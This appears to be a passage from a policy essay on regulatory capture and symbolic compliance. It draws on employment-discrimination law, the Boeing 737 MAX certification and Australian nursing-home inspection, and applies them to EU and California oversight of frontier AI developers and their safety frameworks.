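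The process starts with an ambiguous law. America's Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment but did not describe how a fair employer makes decisions. Employers responded with visible signs of good faith, such as equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which they copied from one another. Managers also adapted the law's aims to suit the business. For example, "diversity" could include differences in style of dress as well as race.

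Employees, lawyers and eventually judges then began to treat the procedures as evidence of fairness. An employer's lawyer could point to the grievance procedure, and a judge might infer from it, without asking whether anyone had ever won a grievance, that the company had not discriminated. Other employers learned that such a procedure was a good defence. Companies could now satisfy the statute more easily, although its wording had not changed.

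Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the last part of this theory in *When organizations rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether judges mentioned an employer's procedures, treated them as relevant, or relied on them without checking whether they worked. This unexamined reliance became more common over the period, and was most likely when the employee had little power or when the judge had to decide something nobody could observe directly, such as the employer's motive.

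*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that, in opinions from the same period, employers were also much more likely to win when judges relied on procedures without examining them. The pattern was especially strong among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, so it is hard to explain as simple sympathy for business.

Neither study can show that a particular employer discriminated. Some employers with good procedures deserved to win, and most disputes never lead to a written opinion. The data also end in 1999 and cover one country's discrimination law. But they track changes in the law over 35 years, whereas the nursing-home studies followed firms for less than two years.

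Internal procedures in other fields have drawn similar doubt. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, notes that American law often reduces a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance system, but finds little evidence that such systems prevent misconduct. Some procedures do work, however. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which employers hired or promoted more women and minorities as managers when they had definite targets and had to answer for missing them, while diversity training did little. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, also argues that managers' reworking of the law is not always harmful.

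*Let's Talk* (2019), which applies the theory to finance, identifies three conditions that encourage merely symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measures of results, and lawyers or other professionals who mediate between the law and the company. All three are present in AI safety. If a model caused a disaster, its developer could show a court a safety framework, a risk committee and an outside evaluation, but the court would learn more by asking how often the committee had delayed a release.

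### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA also certifies aircraft designs and has long let manufacturers' engineers do part of this work. Boeing selected and paid the engineers who checked its designs on the agency's behalf. This gave the agency expertise it would have struggled to hire, and American airlines had an excellent safety record under the system. Then two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

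In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor set off MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing employees had noted in 2013 that emphasising MCAS as a "new function" might lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and an engineer who represented the agency agreed. The majority staff of the House transportation committee published this account in their 2020 final report on the aircraft.

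Boeing later made MCAS more powerful. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. In 2019 a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities similarly concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

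Officials also accepted some of Boeing's arguments when they did have the facts. American rules let the maker of a modified aircraft follow an older requirement if meeting the new one would be "impractical". Boeing used this exception to avoid fitting the 737 MAX with a fully modern system for alerting pilots to faults. The House report also found that the agency's managers had overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing on the protection of the rudder cables.

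Boeing's dishonesty explains part of the failure. In January 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived officials about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. A jury later acquitted the only pilot charged. A more independent agency might have been deceived too, although more of its own engineers would have had a chance to notice. The case can't show how often delegation fails, because investigators studied this aircraft only after it crashed.

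A developer could stretch the EU code's exemption from outside testing for "similarly safe or safer" models, much as Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to an existing system. A developer short of time has a reason to emphasise what its new model has in common with an older one. The AI Office could guard against this by asking for evidence of similarity before release and having staff who have not worked with the developer check it.

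### Complaints about the drafting of the EU code

Companies can also influence a rule's meaning while it is still being drafted. Independent experts led the drafting of the EU code, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained that developers had privileged access. Developers had their own workshops with the experts, while civil-society groups mostly had to rely on written comments and large online meetings.

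When the Commission set up the process in 2024, it explained that developers would get the workshops because the code was mainly addressed to them, and it promised to give the other participants the minutes. That is a good reason to ask developers about feasibility, since only a developer can explain whether a proposed test would work on its systems, but it is a weaker reason to ask them how much risk the public should bear.

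Unequal access doesn't prove unequal influence. In March 2025 several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act objected that the third draft of the code made it optional to assess some risks, including those to fundamental rights. The final code requires signatories to consider such risks when identifying systemic risks, but it automatically treats only four kinds of danger as systemic, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta then refused to sign because it thought the code went beyond the Act. Neither side got everything it wanted, though Meta's objection doesn't prove that the code is strict.

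Comparing successive drafts would provide better evidence. A researcher could list every weakened clause and check whether only developers had asked for the change, whether other participants had supported it, and what reason the experts gave. The complaint would be much stronger if the experts had published no reason for most of the changes that only developers wanted.

### Could weak safety frameworks become the norm?

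Developers' safety frameworks are the AI documents most like the procedures that Edelman studied. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

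The researchers also calculated the score a company would get if it matched the best existing practice among the 12 companies on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Whole framework | 18% | 54% |

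Many of the low scores came from vague language. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Several measured their risk against competitors' models, as in the marginal-risk clauses that the AI Office has tried to restrict. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification.

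An official who has read "as appropriate" in 12 frameworks may hesitate to reject a thirteenth that uses the same words. Developers could also argue that "state of the art" in the EU code means whatever most of them do. The AI Office could respond by citing the practices in the right-hand column of the table, each of which at least one company has already found feasible. Meeting that standard would triple the median score without anyone having to invent a new method. But this approach might also make companies reluctant to be the first to publish a demanding commitment, because the AI Office could then expect it of everyone.

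The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company with a vague framework may still be careful in practice. The researchers checked whether a framework contained a commitment rather than how good the commitment was, and they admit that scoring involved judgement. They work or used to work for SaferAI, and one of them, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the framework they used as a benchmark.

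The scores also date from before SB 53 took effect and before the Commission could fine developers. Repeating the study with the same criteria would show whether companies' promises had since become more specific or vaguer.

### A third party at the table

Ayres and Braithwaite, whose enforcement pyramid resembles the AI Act's sequence of powers, recognised that cooperation creates an opportunity for capture. An official and a company that meet often and trust each other can solve problems faster, but they can also agree to ignore them. As a remedy, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed "tripartism", which adds a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see all the information the regulator has, take part in the negotiations, and have the same power as the regulator to take the firm to court.

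The power to sue limits what the official can offer. If the AI Office privately told a developer that five days of outside testing was enough, a group with this power could challenge that in court. The developer would then have less to gain from winning over the official. Companies might try to win over the group instead, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place.

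Tripartism slows negotiations, and companies may say less in front of a group that can sue them. The group also needs people who understand the models, and it may struggle to pay them without industry money. It might care mostly about one danger, such as job losses or biological weapons, and accept a weak reading of every other rule. Companies could reasonably ask whom the group represents and what would happen if it leaked their secrets.

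Australia's nursing-home regulation offers a partial test of this approach. *The Politics of Legalism* (1995) discusses how advocacy groups, the industry and the government reached a consensus on the regulation. Homes that disagreed with a rating could also go to a review panel of industry, government and consumer-group members. Makkai and Braithwaite report that homes rarely used it, partly because most managers agreed with their ratings. In any case, an appeal panel for dissatisfied companies would do little to correct a rating that was too generous.

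A modest version for AI would let one or two public-interest representatives join the Signatory Taskforce when it discusses what a clause means. They would leave when a company described one of its own incidents. The EU's Advisory Forum already brings in outside groups, but it meets separately and may learn of an interpretation only after developers have begun to follow it.

### Expert staff and the revolving door

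A regulator with its own engineers depends less on a company's account of its product. Such engineers are expensive, and many who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or could earn far more at one. Hiring them may not be enough, because managers can overrule them, as the dispute over the 737 MAX's rudder cables showed. An agency could require a manager who rejects a specialist's safety objection to explain why in writing, and keep both the objection and the explanation for an inspector general or a court.

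People often propose limits on moving between a regulator and the industry. In *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1992) studied Australian nursing-home inspectors and found three separate kinds of capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with firms' problems, and having less tough attitudes to enforcement. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry had less tough attitudes. The other two kinds were more common among inspectors who hoped to get a job there.

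These attitudes and career histories explained little about how tough the inspectors were in practice, and the tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends mostly on the situation and that restricting job moves was a flawed policy. They studied inspectors of small organisations, and a job offer from an AI developer might tempt an official much more.

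De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why it is hard to police companies that reward helpful officials with jobs. A bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower could expose, but officials can see that companies hire people who were helpful to them without any agreement being made. In their theoretical model, closing the revolving door between regulators and industry can prevent capture but creates other inefficiencies. For example, an agency that banned its staff from joining AI developers for five years might attract few good engineers.

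Rotating officials between companies is a milder alternative, but the regulator loses knowledge with each move. If an official needs six months to learn how a developer tests its models, one who moves every two years spends a quarter of the time learning. The AI Office could assign two officials to each developer and move them in alternate years, so that one always knows the history. With only 36 people in its evaluation unit, even this would be difficult.

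### Reasons, review dates and courts

If the AI Office published its reasons for deciding which "exceptional circumstances" justify a marginal-risk clause, a rival firm or a university could point out a case the office had missed. But writing up those reasons takes staff time, and a careful official may delay useful advice until lawyers have approved every sentence.

A review date makes it easier to correct an early mistake. Suppose the AI Office accepts a testing method for 18 months. After that, the developer has to show that the method still works on its current models, so the office doesn't have to prove that it has failed. But a company may spend heavily on a method it has to abandon, and officials who are short of time may renew methods without checking them.

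Courts can reject an interpretation that suits both the company and the regulator, but only if someone brings a case. A non-profit group that thinks the AI Office has been too lenient would usually have to show that a decision affected it directly and individually, which is very difficult under EU law. Informal advice may not count as a decision. In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties for a breach of SB 53.

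The public also can't count on judges to check whether a company's procedures work in practice, as the American discrimination cases show. Legislators could help by telling courts what to examine. For a safety framework, this might include how often test results had changed release decisions, who could stop a release, and whether anyone had ever done so.

### Public interpretations and private facts

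Most of these safeguards require some openness, but a developer is unlikely to explain why it cut a test short if a competitor or a plaintiff will soon read the explanation. If nothing becomes public, outsiders cannot tell whether the official asked a hard question or gave in. The Taskforce's summaries protect members' secrets, but they have left out details that other developers need.

The AI Office could publish its interpretation of a rule separately from the details of a particular company's case. After hearing about the five-day test, it might announce within a month that five days is too short for testing a new model with strong hacking abilities, because evaluators need time to repeat failed attacks. The announcement would not name the developer, and the test results and the developer's explanation would stay confidential for longer.

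The length of the delay before officials released a developer's explanation would affect what the developer was willing to say. California's Unfair Competition Law generally gives plaintiffs four years to sue. If officials released the explanation after three years, plaintiffs could still use it, so a cautious lawyer would advise the developer to say little. A five-year delay would usually remove that risk, but by then the officials might have left and the model would be out of date.

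In the meantime, someone independent has to check that the public summary is accurate. A public-interest representative could read the confidential record under a duty of secrecy and compare it with the summary. If the summary left out a concession to the developer, the representative would need the right to say publicly that it was misleading, even if they couldn't explain why.
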